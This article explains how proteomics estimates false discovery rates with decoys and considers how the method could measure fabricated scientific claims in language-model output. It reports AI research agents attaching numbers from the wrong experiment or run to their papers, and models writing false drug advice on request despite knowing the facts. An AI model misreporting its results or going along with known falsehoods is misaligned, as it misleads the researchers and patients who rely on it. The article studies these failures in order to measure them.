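# Using decoys to estimate how much model-generated scientific knowledge is fabricated

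## How proteomics counts false identifications with decoys

Researchers use target-decoy estimation to work out how many entries in a long list are wrong without checking each one. They mix the real candidates, called targets, with candidates they know to be false, called decoys. They then run their usual selection over the mixture and count the decoys that get through. If false targets get through about as often as decoys, the count gives roughly the number of errors among the accepted targets. The method was developed in proteomics, the large-scale study of the proteins in a cell, tissue or body fluid, and *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* (Yi and Fu, 2026) describes it as still the standard approach there.

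Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI research agents, also produce scientific claims in bulk, and some of those claims are fabricated. The decoy method used in proteomics might also give a fabrication rate for these claims. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have applied the whole method to model output, though several studies from that year use parts of it. Whether it can be applied there depends mostly on the assumptions behind its use in proteomics.

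### From a protein sample to a list of matches

Whole proteins are hard to analyse, so laboratories usually first cut them into shorter chains of amino acids, called peptides, with an enzyme such as trypsin. Cappadona, Baker and colleagues (2012) describe the next steps in *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics*. Liquid chromatography separates the peptides so that they reach the mass spectrometer at different times. The mass spectrometer gives them an electric charge, measures their mass relative to that charge, and every few seconds selects tens of them to break into fragments. The fragments of one peptide produce a spectrum, a row of peaks at different masses. Certain gaps between the peaks match the masses of single amino acids, so a good spectrum contains enough information to recover the peptide's sequence.

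A program called a search engine assigns a peptide sequence to each spectrum. It starts from a database of protein sequences, usually those of the organism under study, and works out which peptides the enzyme would cut from them. For each spectrum, it selects the peptides whose mass is close enough to the measured mass, predicts the fragments each would produce, and scores how well they match the measured ones. The peptide with the highest score becomes the identification. Proteomics researchers call this peptide and its spectrum a peptide-spectrum match.

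A search can rank a peptide first even when the correct one isn't in the database. Moore, Young and Lee (2002) pointed out in *Qscore* that Sequest, a popular search engine at the time, returns a best match whenever at least one peptide in the database falls within the mass tolerance, which happens even with a very small database. For example, trypsin digests itself a little, so its own fragments turn up in samples, and one of these has the sequence LGEHNIDVLEGNEQFINAAK. When they searched its spectrum against a database that contained no real proteins, Sequest returned SLSHVAKGLVKVNGGTILCKM.

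A wrong match can also meet the acceptance criteria. In another of their cases, the correct peptide came from the human protein endoplasmin, and the runner-up came from an unrelated vaccinia virus protein. The runner-up would have met the criteria if the human sequence had been missing from the database.

The correct peptide is often missing from the database. *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion* (2020) separates "native" spectra, whose peptide is in the database, from "foreign" spectra, whose peptide is not. Every possible match for a foreign spectrum is wrong. A native spectrum can also be matched wrongly, if another candidate scores higher than the correct peptide. Noise, poor fragmentation, chemical modifications that the search leaves out and molecules that are not peptides cause further errors. Jeong, Kim and Bandeira (2012), in *False discovery rates in spectral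 identification*, put the share of plausible matches in most experiments at only 20 to 40%. Cappadona and colleagues, writing in the same year, reported that the best tools identified over half of all spectra, but even by that figure a large part of the raw output is wrong.

Experiments often produce millions of spectra, and Jeong and colleagues call it humanly impossible to validate the resulting lists of matches by hand. Experts also accept some false matches. Moore and colleagues took the matches that 511 good yeast spectra had produced against their database of false proteins, and checked them by hand with the criteria they used for real work. Thirty passed, and they put the share of false matches that an expert would accept at about 5% (30 out of 511 is nearer 6%).

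### Decoys and the false discovery rate

Moore and colleagues had made their false database by writing every protein sequence backwards. They named the reversed yeast database "tsaey" and the reversed version of "nr", a large general database, "rn". Reversal keeps the amino acid composition, the lengths of the proteins and the family resemblances between them, but not the actual sequences. Many matches to "rn" nevertheless scored above the cut-offs that other laboratories then treated as significant, so passing a fixed cut-off did not show that a match was correct.

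The 2002 paper used reversed databases to test a formula for how many matches a protein should collect by chance. In *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications*, Elias and Gygi (2007) made a fuller case for using decoys to count errors. They argued from the observed frequencies of decoy matches that the method's main assumptions were reasonable and that targets and decoys should be searched together. They also found that different ways of making decoys, including the common ones of reversing and shuffling, work about equally well if researchers take certain precautions.

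What the decoys estimate needs some care, because two quantities with similar names are easy to run together. Suppose a laboratory accepts every target match that scores above some threshold. Let *T* be the number of accepted targets and *F* the number of those that are in fact false. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is *F*/*T*, the false share of this particular list. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of that proportion over repetitions of the experiment:

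FDR = E[*F* / max(*T*, 1)]

Here E stands for the average, and the "max" only prevents division by zero when the list is empty. If a laboratory ran the same sample many times, the false share might be 0.7% in one run and 1.4% in another (invented figures), and the FDR would be the long-run average.

A scientist with one list would like to know its FDP, but *F* is unknown and changes from run to run. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* that proteomics therefore controls the average FDP instead. According to He, Fu and colleagues (2015) in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*, papers in the field often confuse the FDP with its average. The confusion matters little for a list of many thousands, whose FDP is usually close to the average, but it matters considerably more for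 a short list.

### Target-decoy competition

The procedure that Jeong and colleagues describe as the most common runs as follows.

1. Reverse the target database to make a decoy database of the same size.
2. Join the two and search every spectrum against the combined database. Keep only the single best match for each spectrum, whether it is a target or a decoy.
3. Sort the surviving matches by score.
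4. Choose a threshold, and count the targets (*T*) and the decoys (*D*) that score above it.
5. Report the accepted targets, with *D*/*T* as the estimated FDR.

Step 2 is the competition. Each spectrum has one place to give away, and targets and decoys compete for it. (Some laboratories search the two databases separately, which brings in a further unknown, the share of all target matches that are false to begin with.)

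The estimate in step 5 assumes that an incorrect identification is as likely to be a decoy as a target. He and colleagues call this the equal-chance assumption and trace it to Elias and Gygi's papers of 2007 and 2010. A correct match can only be to a target, because no decoy sequence is in the sample. A false match is an accidental resemblance between a spectrum and a sequence that did not produce it, so it should be equally likely to involve a target or a decoy if the two halves of the database are alike in size and composition.

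A false match is equally likely to land on a target or a decoy. The false matches above the threshold should therefore split about evenly, so the number that land on decoys, *D*, estimates the number that land on targets, *F*. *F* can't be counted directly because the false target matches are mixed in with the correct ones. The FDR is the average of *F*/*T*, where *T* is the number of target matches above the threshold, so substituting *D* for *F* gives the estimate *D*/*T*. This derivation doesn't require a model of how scores behave or knowledge of which target matches are false.

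An invented example shows how a laboratory would use this to choose its threshold:

| Score threshold | Accepted targets (*T*) | Accepted decoys (*D*) | Estimated FDR (*D*/*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 45 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 30 | 6,500 | 520 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 adds 2,000 targets and roughly 47 more errors. Lowering it again to 30 adds 1,500 more targets, of which perhaps 470 are false. A laboratory that wants an FDR of 1%, a common choice, would stop at 45 and publish 5,000 identifications, expecting about 50 of them to be wrong without knowing which. The estimate applies to the list as a whole, and a match that barely cleared the threshold is much more likely to be false than one near the top.

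Elias and Gygi's original formula, 2*D*/(*T* + *D*), gives a different rate for the same counts: 100/5,050, or just under 2%. It describes the list of all 5,050 matches above the threshold, decoys included. The 50 decoys are certainly false, and about 50 of the targets are false too, so about 100 matches are wrong. The formula that gives 1% describes the final list, after the laboratory has removed the decoys and about 50 errors remain among 5,000 targets.

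The combined figure overstates the error rate when it is applied to the list of targets alone. Jeong and colleagues measured the effect by planting matches that they knew to be false and using them to make a second, better-informed estimate of the true rate. In one search they set the estimated FDR to 5%. With *D*/*T* they accepted 1,578 targets, and the better-informed estimate was 4.7%. With the doubled formula they accepted 1,452, and the estimate was 2.3%. The doubled formula had set a stricter threshold than intended, which lost about 8% of the identifications. Jeong and colleagues note that Elias and Gygi themselves later favoured *D*/*T*, because decoys are easy to recognise and remove.

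The coin argument leaves a gap. Even if *D* equals *F* on average, it doesn't follow that *D*/*T* equals *F*/*T* on average, because *T* itself contains the false targets and so moves with *F*. He and colleagues closed the gap with a proof that, at any fixed threshold, the estimate errs on the safe side. The simplified version is short. Take an outcome with *a* false targets, *b* decoys and *c* correct targets above the threshold. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, the mirror-image outcome, with *b* false targets and *a* decoys, is exactly as probable. Add up the estimates over the two outcomes, subtract the true proportions, and what remains is

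(*a* − *b*)² / ((*a* + *c*)(*b* + *c*))

A square is never negative, so the estimate is on average at least as large as the truth. As a made-up example, let *c* be 90. With 10 false targets and 20 decoys, the true proportion is 10% and the estimate is 20%. With 20 false targets and 10 decoys, the true proportion is about 18.2% and the estimate is about 9.1%. Averaged over the two cases, the true proportion is 14.1% and the estimate is 14.5%. The bias is small, but when counts are this low, a single estimate can be off by a factor of two.

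The estimate also holds only for what the researcher counted. One peptide can produce many spectra, so correct matches often share the same few peptides, while false matches tend to scatter over different ones. Jeong and colleagues searched spectra from ten runs of a mixture of 18 proteins, together with spectra that did not belong to it. At an estimated FDR of 5% per match, they accepted 19,501 matches. These matches represented 1,628 distinct peptides, of which about 43% were false. Keeping only the best match for each peptide before counting decoys reduced the false share to about 9%, still above the nominal 5%.

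### Fabricated, misattributed and mistaken claims

Like Sequest, an LLM asked for a result will usually produce one, whether or not it has anything to base it on. But its false scientific claims arise in several ways. A claim is fabricated if the model presents it as fact without any source or finding behind it, such as an accuracy figure for an experiment that was never run. A claim is misattributed if its content exists somewhere but the model has attached it to the wrong experiment, object or source. A claim is merely mistaken if the model accurately reports a real source that is wrong, or draws a bad inference from results it did obtain.

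In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers written by nine AI research agents, each of which had attempted fifteen open research problems. An LLM judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, although commentators had tended to describe such integrity failures as invention. The obvious automatic test is to check whether a number appears anywhere in the files, but this test accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers. This is one benchmark and a small sample, and the balance may well differ for models that answer questions from memory.

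Labelling of this sort is slow because somebody has to find the run that a number supposedly came from and decide whether it fits. The hand-labelled claims came from 18 of the 135 papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a stricter program that checks whether the text around a number points to the right result. When it certified a claim, human annotators agreed 92% of the time, but it certified only about a quarter of the claims. The annotators judged most of the remainder traceable as well (57% in one sample, 72% in the other), so counting the uncertified claims as false would badly overstate the error rate. A decoy count would need only a set of false claims that the model accepts about as often as its own false claims, so nobody would have to judge each claim.

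## What would be a target, a decoy and a match in model output

A laboratory makes decoys by reversing the sequences in a protein database, but a language model has no such database. Most parts of the proteomics method still have some counterpart in model output, though several fit badly.

| In proteomics | In model output | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | The source, data or result file that a claim reports on | Good where such a record exists; a model answering from memory may have none |
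| Database of candidate peptides | Every claim the model could write | Poor, because nobody can list them |
| Target: a natural peptide | A scientific claim by the model | Good |
| Decoy: a reversed or shuffled sequence | A deliberately false claim | Fair, because an altered sentence can turn out to be true |
| Search engine's score | The score or verdict of a verifier, a program (often another LLM) that judges claims | Fair, because the verifier may share the model's errors |
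| Match: the best peptide for a spectrum | Acceptance of a claim | Depends on the design |

### An open space and missing evidence

A search engine picks from a closed list, so a researcher can add decoys to the list and the engine will score them with the rest. An LLM composes its answer piece by piece from an open-ended set of possible sentences, so there is no list to which a researcher could add false claims.

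Proteomics has the same difficulty with *de novo* sequencing, in which a program works out a peptide's sequence from its spectrum without a database. In *NovoBoard*, Tran, Qiao and colleagues (2024) point out that such a program looks for the best possible sequence for each spectrum, so a random decoy peptide will rarely match better. They instead made decoy spectra by replacing some peaks in each real spectrum with the same number of peaks drawn from the whole dataset, then ran the program on both the real and decoy spectra.

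The error estimate then depended on how many peaks they replaced. For a program called GraphNovo, the estimate was too high when they replaced 50% of the peaks, about right at 60% and too low at 70%. Other programs needed 40 to 50%. Tran and colleagues found the right percentage for each program using spectra whose peptides a database search had already identified. A laboratory without such spectra would not know which percentage to choose. Mabona, Eloff and colleagues (2025), in *De novo peptide sequencing rescoring and FDR estimation with Winnow*, go further and say that *de novo* sequencing cannot benefit from target-decoy methods at all.

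Decoys are much easier to use with language models when the candidates come from a closed list. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses them to audit where models make mistakes. It searches a library of yes/no descriptions of test examples for ones under which the model errs unusually often. A decoy is a description whose yes/no values the audit has shuffled among the examples. The number of decoys that pass the threshold shows how many of the real descriptions probably passed by luck. But the candidates in that audit are hypotheses about a model's errors, not claims that the model made.

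For the claims themselves, a researcher can put the falsehood into the question, much as Tran and colleagues put it into the spectrum. Alternatively, the researcher can wait until the model has written its claims, which then form a finite list, and add decoys to that list before a verifier checks it.

An equivalent of the spectrum is harder to find in model output. A mass spectrometer produces its measurements without reference to the database, but when an LLM answers from memory, there may be no independent record to compare the claim with. A second LLM used as a verifier has probably been trained on much of the same text, so it may rate a false claim as likely for the same reason the first one produced it.

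Some settings are better because they provide a file or a source that serves as the spectrum. The research agents that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied left result files. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) told models to cite sources for their factual claims, and its verifier fetched the full text of those sources where it could.

### Design A: ask about invented subjects

In design A, a researcher makes up subjects that do not exist, asks the model about each one, and counts the replies that supply information instead of declining:

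answer rate = replies that supply information / questions about invented subjects

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and used an LLM to judge whether the model abstained in each reply. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) invented 200 names of bacteria and asked models to rate how much they knew about each. They counted any rating other than "NA" as a hallucination, so their test measures claimed familiarity rather than fabricated findings.

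The counterpart in proteomics is the set of spectra that Jeong and colleagues planted. These spectra came from antibodies missing from the database, so any match to them was false.

Design A measures how readily a model answers when there is nothing to know, which depends partly on the question. Across the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on their full set, the rate was 33.4% when models were asked what a term meant and 16.2% when they were asked whether it existed.

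The answer rate is a share of questions about things that don't exist, so it can't be read as a fabrication rate, which is a share of answers about real things.

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions about invented species. Let *k* be the share of real species that it has learned about. Assume that it always answers correctly about those, and that it answers 30% of the time about the others, making up what it says. Then

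fabricated share of answers = 0.3(1 − *k*) / (*k* + 0.3(1 − *k*))

In a hypothetical example, two models are asked about 1,000 real species. Both answer 30% of questions about invented species, and they fabricate answers at the same rate for real species they haven't learned about. A model that has learned about 900 of the real species gives 900 correct answers and 30 fabricated ones, so 3.2% of its answers are fabricated. A model that has learned about only 200 gives 200 correct answers and 240 fabricated ones, so 54.5% are fabricated. The fabricated share of a model's answers about real species matches its 30% answer rate on invented species only if it has learned about 41% of the real ones.

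Results on real subjects show the same dependence. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts models' replies about real entities into aligned with the facts, hallucinated and abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both aligned on 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Gemma hardly ever abstained. Of the answers they gave, about 44% and 60% were hallucinated. Estimating a fabrication rate therefore requires knowing both how much the model has learned and how readily it guesses, and design A estimates only the second. Even that estimate may be off, since Fan and colleagues found that models guess more readily about obscure real artworks and papers than about invented ones.

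### Design B: mix false statements among the claims

In design B, the model first writes its claims. The researcher mixes decoys into the list, and a verifier accepts or rejects each item separately:

decoy acceptance rate = accepted decoys / all decoys

*Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a large source of material for such decoys. It contains 21,525 correct statements from 62 textbooks and 21,494 false ones that the model DeepSeek-R1 made from them, for instance by swapping concepts, reversing cause and effect, altering details or widening a statement's scope. The model's instructions were to use a professional tone and introduce definite, uncontroversial errors. Human annotators checked whether the statements were self-contained and correctly formatted, which does not require subject expertise, so whether the false statements are really false depends mostly on DeepSeek-R1.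 Liang and colleagues wanted the statements for exam questions, but a researcher using design B would also want decoys that resemble the claims under test in subject and style.

The decoy acceptance rate measures how often the verifier accepts false claims, not how many false claims the model wrote. A hypothetical verifier that accepts 10% of false claims would accept 10 out of 100, or 50 out of 500. To calculate a false discovery rate from the decoy acceptance rate, a researcher also needs π0, the share of claims that were false to begin with, just as laboratories do when they search the two databases separately.

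### Design C: make each claim compete with its own decoy

Only design C reproduces the competition that proteomics relies on.

1. For each claim, write one decoy that matches it in subject, length and style but is false.
2. Show the verifier both, in random order and without labels.
3. Keep the one that the verifier prefers, with its score.
4. Above a chosen score, count the winning claims (*T*) and the winning decoys (*D*).
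5. Discard the decoys and report the *T* claims, with *D*/*T* as their estimated FDR.

*A learned score function improves the power of mass spectrometry database search* describes the closest model for Design C in proteomics, called double competition. The procedure shuffles each target peptide to make a decoy paired with it. Targets and decoys first compete for each spectrum, and then each target peptide competes with its paired decoy. Design C uses only the second competition.

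Decoys could be made with a method from *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which studies filters that remove doubtful claims from model answers. An LLM rewrites each claim into a plausible falsehood, then judges whether the result could have been one of its own outputs. The process repeats until the answer is yes. The study used these false claims to stress-test the filters, but a researcher could also use them as decoys.

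In an invented example, we have 1,000 pairs and keep every winner. The model's claim wins 940 times and the decoy wins 60 times. If true claims always beat their decoys, the model's claim was false in all 60 pairs that the decoy won. A false claim should win about as often as it loses, so about 60 of the 940 winning claims are also false. The estimated FDR is 60/940, or 6.4%.

The 6.4% applies to the 940 claims that survived, so it is the relevant figure for someone who plans to use the filtered list. The original 1,000 contained about 120 false claims (the 60 that lost and roughly 60 that won), so the model was wrong about 12% of the time. The doubled formula of Elias and Gygi also gives 12% for these counts (2 × 60/1,000).

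The example assumed that true claims always win. That is reasonable in proteomics, but a verifier of scientific claims can be wrong. *Euston* (2026) used 200 pairs, each made up of a correct statement and a corrupted version, to test a model trained to check mathematics. The model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of pairs and was right in 84.1% of those, which gives 69 wins for the true statement and 13 for the corrupted one. Under Design C, the estimated FDR would be 13/69, or 19%, although every original statement was true. Before training, the same model picked the corrupted statement 25 times and the true one 17 times, so the estimate would have been 147%. Errors of this kind make the estimate too high, which is the cautious direction, but a weak verifier makes it useless.

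In the other 118 pairs, the trained model gave both statements the same verdict. *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion* allows either throwing ties out or breaking them at random, since false targets win half the time in both cases. But the choice matters for true claims. Breaking the 118 ties at random would give the decoys about 59 more wins and raise the estimate from 19% to about 56%. Throwing the ties out avoids this, but the estimate then covers less than half of the claims.

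A verifier can avoid ties if its instructions force a choice. *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (2025), which ranks items through repeated pairwise choices, gives a model two claims with their abstracts and asks which is more likely to be true. If both are true, the model must pick the one it is more confident about. In design C, pairs in which both claims are false matter most, because the estimate depends on the verifier choosing evenly between them.

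The order in which the two claims are shown can bias the estimate. When the claim-checking system in *SciTrue* (2026) chose which of two images supported a claim, it was right 97% of the time if the supporting image came first and 82% if it came second. Suppose that in the invented example the model's claim always came first, and that it therefore won 60% of the contests in which both claims were false. The 120 false claims would then split into 72 wins and 48 losses. The estimate would be 48/952, or 5.0%, when the true figure was 72/952, or 7.6%. Randomizing the order removes this bias on average. *SciTrue* recommends asking in both orders and accepting a choice only if the two answers agree, which brings back some of the ties.

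### Claims, answers and documents

A rate also needs a unit, and Fan and colleagues use two. For questions about law, medicine and research, they divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could check. For computer code, they count a whole response as hallucinated if any part of it is, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same response.

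Error rates per claim and per answer can differ widely. In another invented example, if 5% of claims are false and each answer contains ten claims that go wrong independently, about 40% of answers contain at least one false claim. Real errors are less independent. Fan and colleagues found that 3 to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply came back later in the conversation, so one fabrication can be counted several times. Proteomics has a similar gap between error rates per match and per peptide. *The mzIdentML Data Standard Version 1.2, Supporting Advances in Proteome Informatics* adds a way to group matches by peptide and report scores for each group, so results can be reported in both units.

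Counting by answer also misses false claims in replies that look safe. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model declined to answer about an invented subject, and 17% contained false information about something else. Asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", one model said no such event was well documented, then described a 2017 flight delay that Jung and Gonen mark as hallucinated. Under Design A, that reply would count as a success.

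For design C, the unit should be a single claim with one detail to alter. "Statement" is too loose a term, because Liang and colleagues' statements range from 8 to 5,366 tokens (pieces of words). The longest must contain dozens of claims, any one of which could make the whole statement false. Whole documents are even less suitable, because each would need a matching false paper as its decoy.

### What counts as false

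A model may invent a claim that happens to be true, such as a correct guess at a melting point. The claim is fabricated because the model didn't take it from any source or finding, but in design C it would normally beat its decoy and pass as a good claim. An estimate made with decoys therefore counts false claims but misses fabricated ones that are true.

A decoy can also be true by accident. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test for programs that check citations, included 113 references that an LLM had made up, but a second check found that 23 of them were real papers. Jung and Gonen treat a term as non-existent if it appears nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, yet a web search flagged 4.6% of their terms as existing. When a verifier correctly accepts a true decoy, the method counts this as an error, which raises the estimate.

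**A true claim with an invented citation** counts as hallucinated for Fan and colleagues, who check separately whether the reference is correct and whether it supports the content, and fail the claim if either check fails. The two failure rates can change by different proportions. On research questions, web search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but its content failures only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A researcher who cares about both needs two sets of decoys, one with false content and real citations to test for content failures, and one with true content and false citations to test for reference failures, and should report a rate for each.

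**A claim can be half true.** One model in the same study described SimpleQA, a set of test questions, as covering diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but the questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time. A decoy that alters a different detail of this claim contains two errors, while the claim contains only one. The verifier will tend to pick the claim, so false claims will win more than half of their contests and the estimate will be too low. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims mostly solves this, though there is still a small risk that changing a wrong detail will correct it by accident.

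**A finding that science has not settled.** Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, had ChatGPT link diseases to drugs, symptoms and genes, and looked for each pair of terms in the abstracts of biomedical papers. They labelled missing pairs "yet to be verified" rather than incorrect. This caution was justified, because counting missing pairs as false would have given two quite different error rates for the same claims. Of the links between diseases and symptoms, 51% were missing from abstracts published between 2009 and 2014, but only 38% from those published between 2020 and 2024.

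A researcher also cannot make a decoy by reversing an unsettled finding, because the reversed version may be true, and both may even be true together. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) points out that two findings can disagree without contradicting each other if they do not describe comparable measurements. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure at one dose and not at another. A plainly false decoy does not solve the problem, because the unsettled claim will nearly always win and be counted as true. It is probably safest to remove unsettled claims before the competition and report how many there were.

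A verifier may also favour claims that fit what a field expects. Zeevi and colleagues wrote sets of logical constraints that no answer could fully satisfy. One answer satisfied more of them, and another satisfied fewer but fitted expected biology better. When given only the constraints, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the answer that satisfied more of them in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 did so in 96%. When the same constraints were presented as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often chose the expected answer instead, while GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected. A verifier with this bias could score a conventional-sounding decoy above a true but surprising finding.

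## Whether decoys are accepted as often as real fabrications

In the design C example, the estimated FDR of 6.4%, based on 60 decoy wins, assumes that a false claim loses to its decoy half the time. The counts can't confirm that assumption. Laboratories face the same problem with spectra, and they have guidelines for building decoys that attract their expected share of false matches, as well as a test that shows whether the decoys do.

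### Building and testing decoys in proteomics

*Current progress and critical challenges to overcome in the bioinformatics* (Miura and Okuda, 2023) quotes in full the five guidelines that Elias and Gygi recommended for decoy databases. The decoy database should be similar to the target database in its mix of amino acids, protein lengths, number of proteins, and number of peptides after the enzyme has cut the proteins. It should also share no peptides with the target database, since a match to a shared peptide could be correct.

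Lee, Park and Kim (2021), in *Comparison of false-discovery rates of various decoy databases*, compared the usual methods of making decoy protein sequences. For a protein with the sequence AGCKDEFR, where each letter stands for an amino acid, reversal gives RFEDKCGA and shuffling might give KDFERCGA. Variants of both methods leave K and R in place, because the enzyme trypsin cuts after them, and rearrange only the letters between them. A fifth method, the de Bruijn method, breaks the sequences into short overlapping strings, links them in a network and changes letters in that network, so a stretch that occurs in several proteins gets the same replacement each time.

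For yeast, all five recipes led to nearly the same number of identifications at an estimated FDR of 1%. For human cells, the two shuffling recipes gave about 6 to 9% fewer than the others. This was because about 77% of the peptides in the human database occur more than once, compared with 7% in the yeast database. If a peptide occurs three times, reversal produces the same decoy each time, but shuffling produces three different ones. The shuffled human databases therefore held more than four distinct decoy peptides for every distinct target peptide. As a result, false matches landed on decoys too often, which made the estimated FDR too high. A laboratory would have thrown away good identifications to bring it down.

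A laboratory can find out how false matches split between target and decoy peptides by making every match false. Elias and Gygi proposed doing this by changing the mass recorded for each peptide. Kim, Lee and Park (2019), in *Target-small decoy search strategy for false discovery rate estimation*, did it with spectra from a human kidney cell line, shifting every recorded mass by 10 daltons, roughly the mass of ten hydrogen atoms. The search engine considered only peptides within 10 parts per million of the shifted mass, so it excluded the correct peptide and every match it returned was wrong. The fragments in each spectrum were left unchanged, so the spectra kept their real noise.

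Kim and colleagues tested whether a smaller decoy database would save time without making the estimate less accurate. With decoys at one-eighth the size of the target database, 624,108 searches produced 0.34 decoy matches for every target match. The ratio was the same whether they counted the best match for each spectrum or any of the next four. It exceeds one-eighth because human proteins share so many peptides that an eighth of the proteins contains far more than an eighth of the distinct peptides. Dividing *D*/*T* by the measured ratio corrects the estimate. With this kind of correction, the smaller databases recovered about 99% of the identifications made with a full-sized one.

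The chance that a false match lands on a decoy need not be one half, or the same for every spectrum, as long as someone has measured it. Lee, Park and Kim (2022), in *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum*, calculated it for each spectrum from the number of target and decoy peptides near its mass. The chance was exactly one half for only 1.14 to 4.85% of spectra, but it was close to one half for most, with some above and some below. Allowing for these differences changed the number of accepted matches in the kidney-cell data by less than 0.3%. With scientific claims, the differences could well be mostly in one direction.

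### Recipes for false scientific statements

Researchers already plant errors in text to test LLMs and the programs that check them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons: natural errors are infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary from model to model and cost a lot to label. The table applies four common recipes to a true statement, "Human insulin has 51 amino acids". (Insulin consists of two chains, and glucagon has 29 amino acids.)

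| Recipe | Decoy | Likely fault | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | "Human trelunin has 51 amino acids" | Too easy for a verifier that can look the name up | Too low |
| | | The name turns out to be real | Too high, if the statement is also true |
| Swapped relation | "Human glucagon has 51 amino acids" | Too easy if the parts plainly don't belong together | Too low |
| Altered number | "Human insulin has 58 amino acids" | Too easy if the number appears nowhere in the source | Too low |
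| | | True by accident if the change is within the measurement error | Too high |
| Falsehood written by a model | "Human insulin has 51 amino acids in a single chain" | Too hard if the instructions ask for deception | Too high |

Decoys that are too easy to spot lose contests that typical false claims would have won, so the decoy count underestimates how many false claims were accepted. The count is too high if decoys are too convincing or are actually true, because they then win too often.

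Invented entities have been tested most thoroughly, mainly under design A. Münch and colleagues asked 57 models about their 200 invented bacteria. There were 50 names of each of four kinds: pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), Latin-sounding names ("Solispira lumina"), a real genus with an invented species name ("Mycobacterium ferrum"), and an invented genus with a real species name ("Temporibacter coli"). Of 11,399 replies, 7,526 were "NA", the answer for an unrecognised name, and 3,835 (33.6%) claimed some knowledge. The other 38 contained no usable rating.

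The 33.6% acceptance rate depends mostly on which models were tested. The rate was 0.5% for gpt-5-nano and 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, so a rate measured on one model is almost no use for estimating another's. It also varied with the prompt, even for a single model. llama-3-8b-instruct claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species with the shortest of three prompts and 74% with the longest.

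Münch and colleagues chart the four kinds of name separately but discuss only the combined rates. The kinds are not equally realistic. "Amber Field" doesn't look like the name of a bacterium, but "Mycobacterium ferrum" does, and a model that knows the genus could reasonably guess that the species is rod-shaped, as mycobacteria generally are. Counting that guess as a fabrication seems harsh.

The study provides little evidence about fabricated findings. A separate prompt made models choose traits such as cell shape or motility, with no option to decline, but it covered only real species, so nobody knows what traits the models would have made up for the invented ones. A low rate of accepting decoys may partly reflect general caution. The best performer, gpt-5-nano, also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did. Jung and Gonen likewise found that the models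 that declined most often on invented subjects declined more often on real ones.

Made-up names often turn out to exist. Of the 109,573 names Jung and Gonen generated, 31,001 (28.3%) appeared in the text collection they used as a check. Of those, 83% appeared at least three times, so most weren't flukes. A researcher who skipped this check would have treated many correct answers as fabrications.

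The names that survived were fairly realistic. Two human raters found invented terms about as well formed as rare real ones, but rated invented names of events and works as less specific than real names (2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale). Models were somewhat more likely to supply information about the more plausible names, with correlations of around 0.2. But even realistic invented names have a weakness in design C, because a verifier with web search will find no trace of them, whereas fabricated claims are often about real proteins, species or experiments.

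Swapped relations avoid that weakness because every name in them is real, but the swap can produce nonsense. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with that of its source text. When the false answers were made by swapping answers between questions, the detectors caught them without flagging any correct ones. On HaluEval, a set of false answers written by ChatGPT, they flagged every correct answer as well. Decoys made by careless swapping would lose nearly every contest, and the estimated FDR would be close to zero however many false claims there were.

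*The Semantic Illusion* calls the HaluEval answers real hallucinations, but *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) classes HaluEval as synthetic because its false answers were deliberately generated by a model and then filtered. *Mycelium* distinguishes synthetic test sets, which create errors directly, from natural ones, which collect the errors that models make in ordinary use, and semi-natural ones, which set up conditions that make errors likely. *The Semantic Illusion* therefore compares a crude method of creating errors with a better one, which gives little evidence of how either compares with natural errors.

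A model can also accept swapped relations that it has the knowledge to reject. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) took 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, and asked models to write advice that treated the two names as different drugs. One such request was to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 complied every time, although earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. When told that they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused 94% of the requests and gave the correct reason.

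Acceptance fell from 100% to 6% even though the falsehood was the same in both cases. A researcher therefore has to ask the verifier about decoys and claims in exactly the same words. If the question assumes the decoy is true but asks the verifier to judge the claim, the resulting ratio reflects the phrasing.

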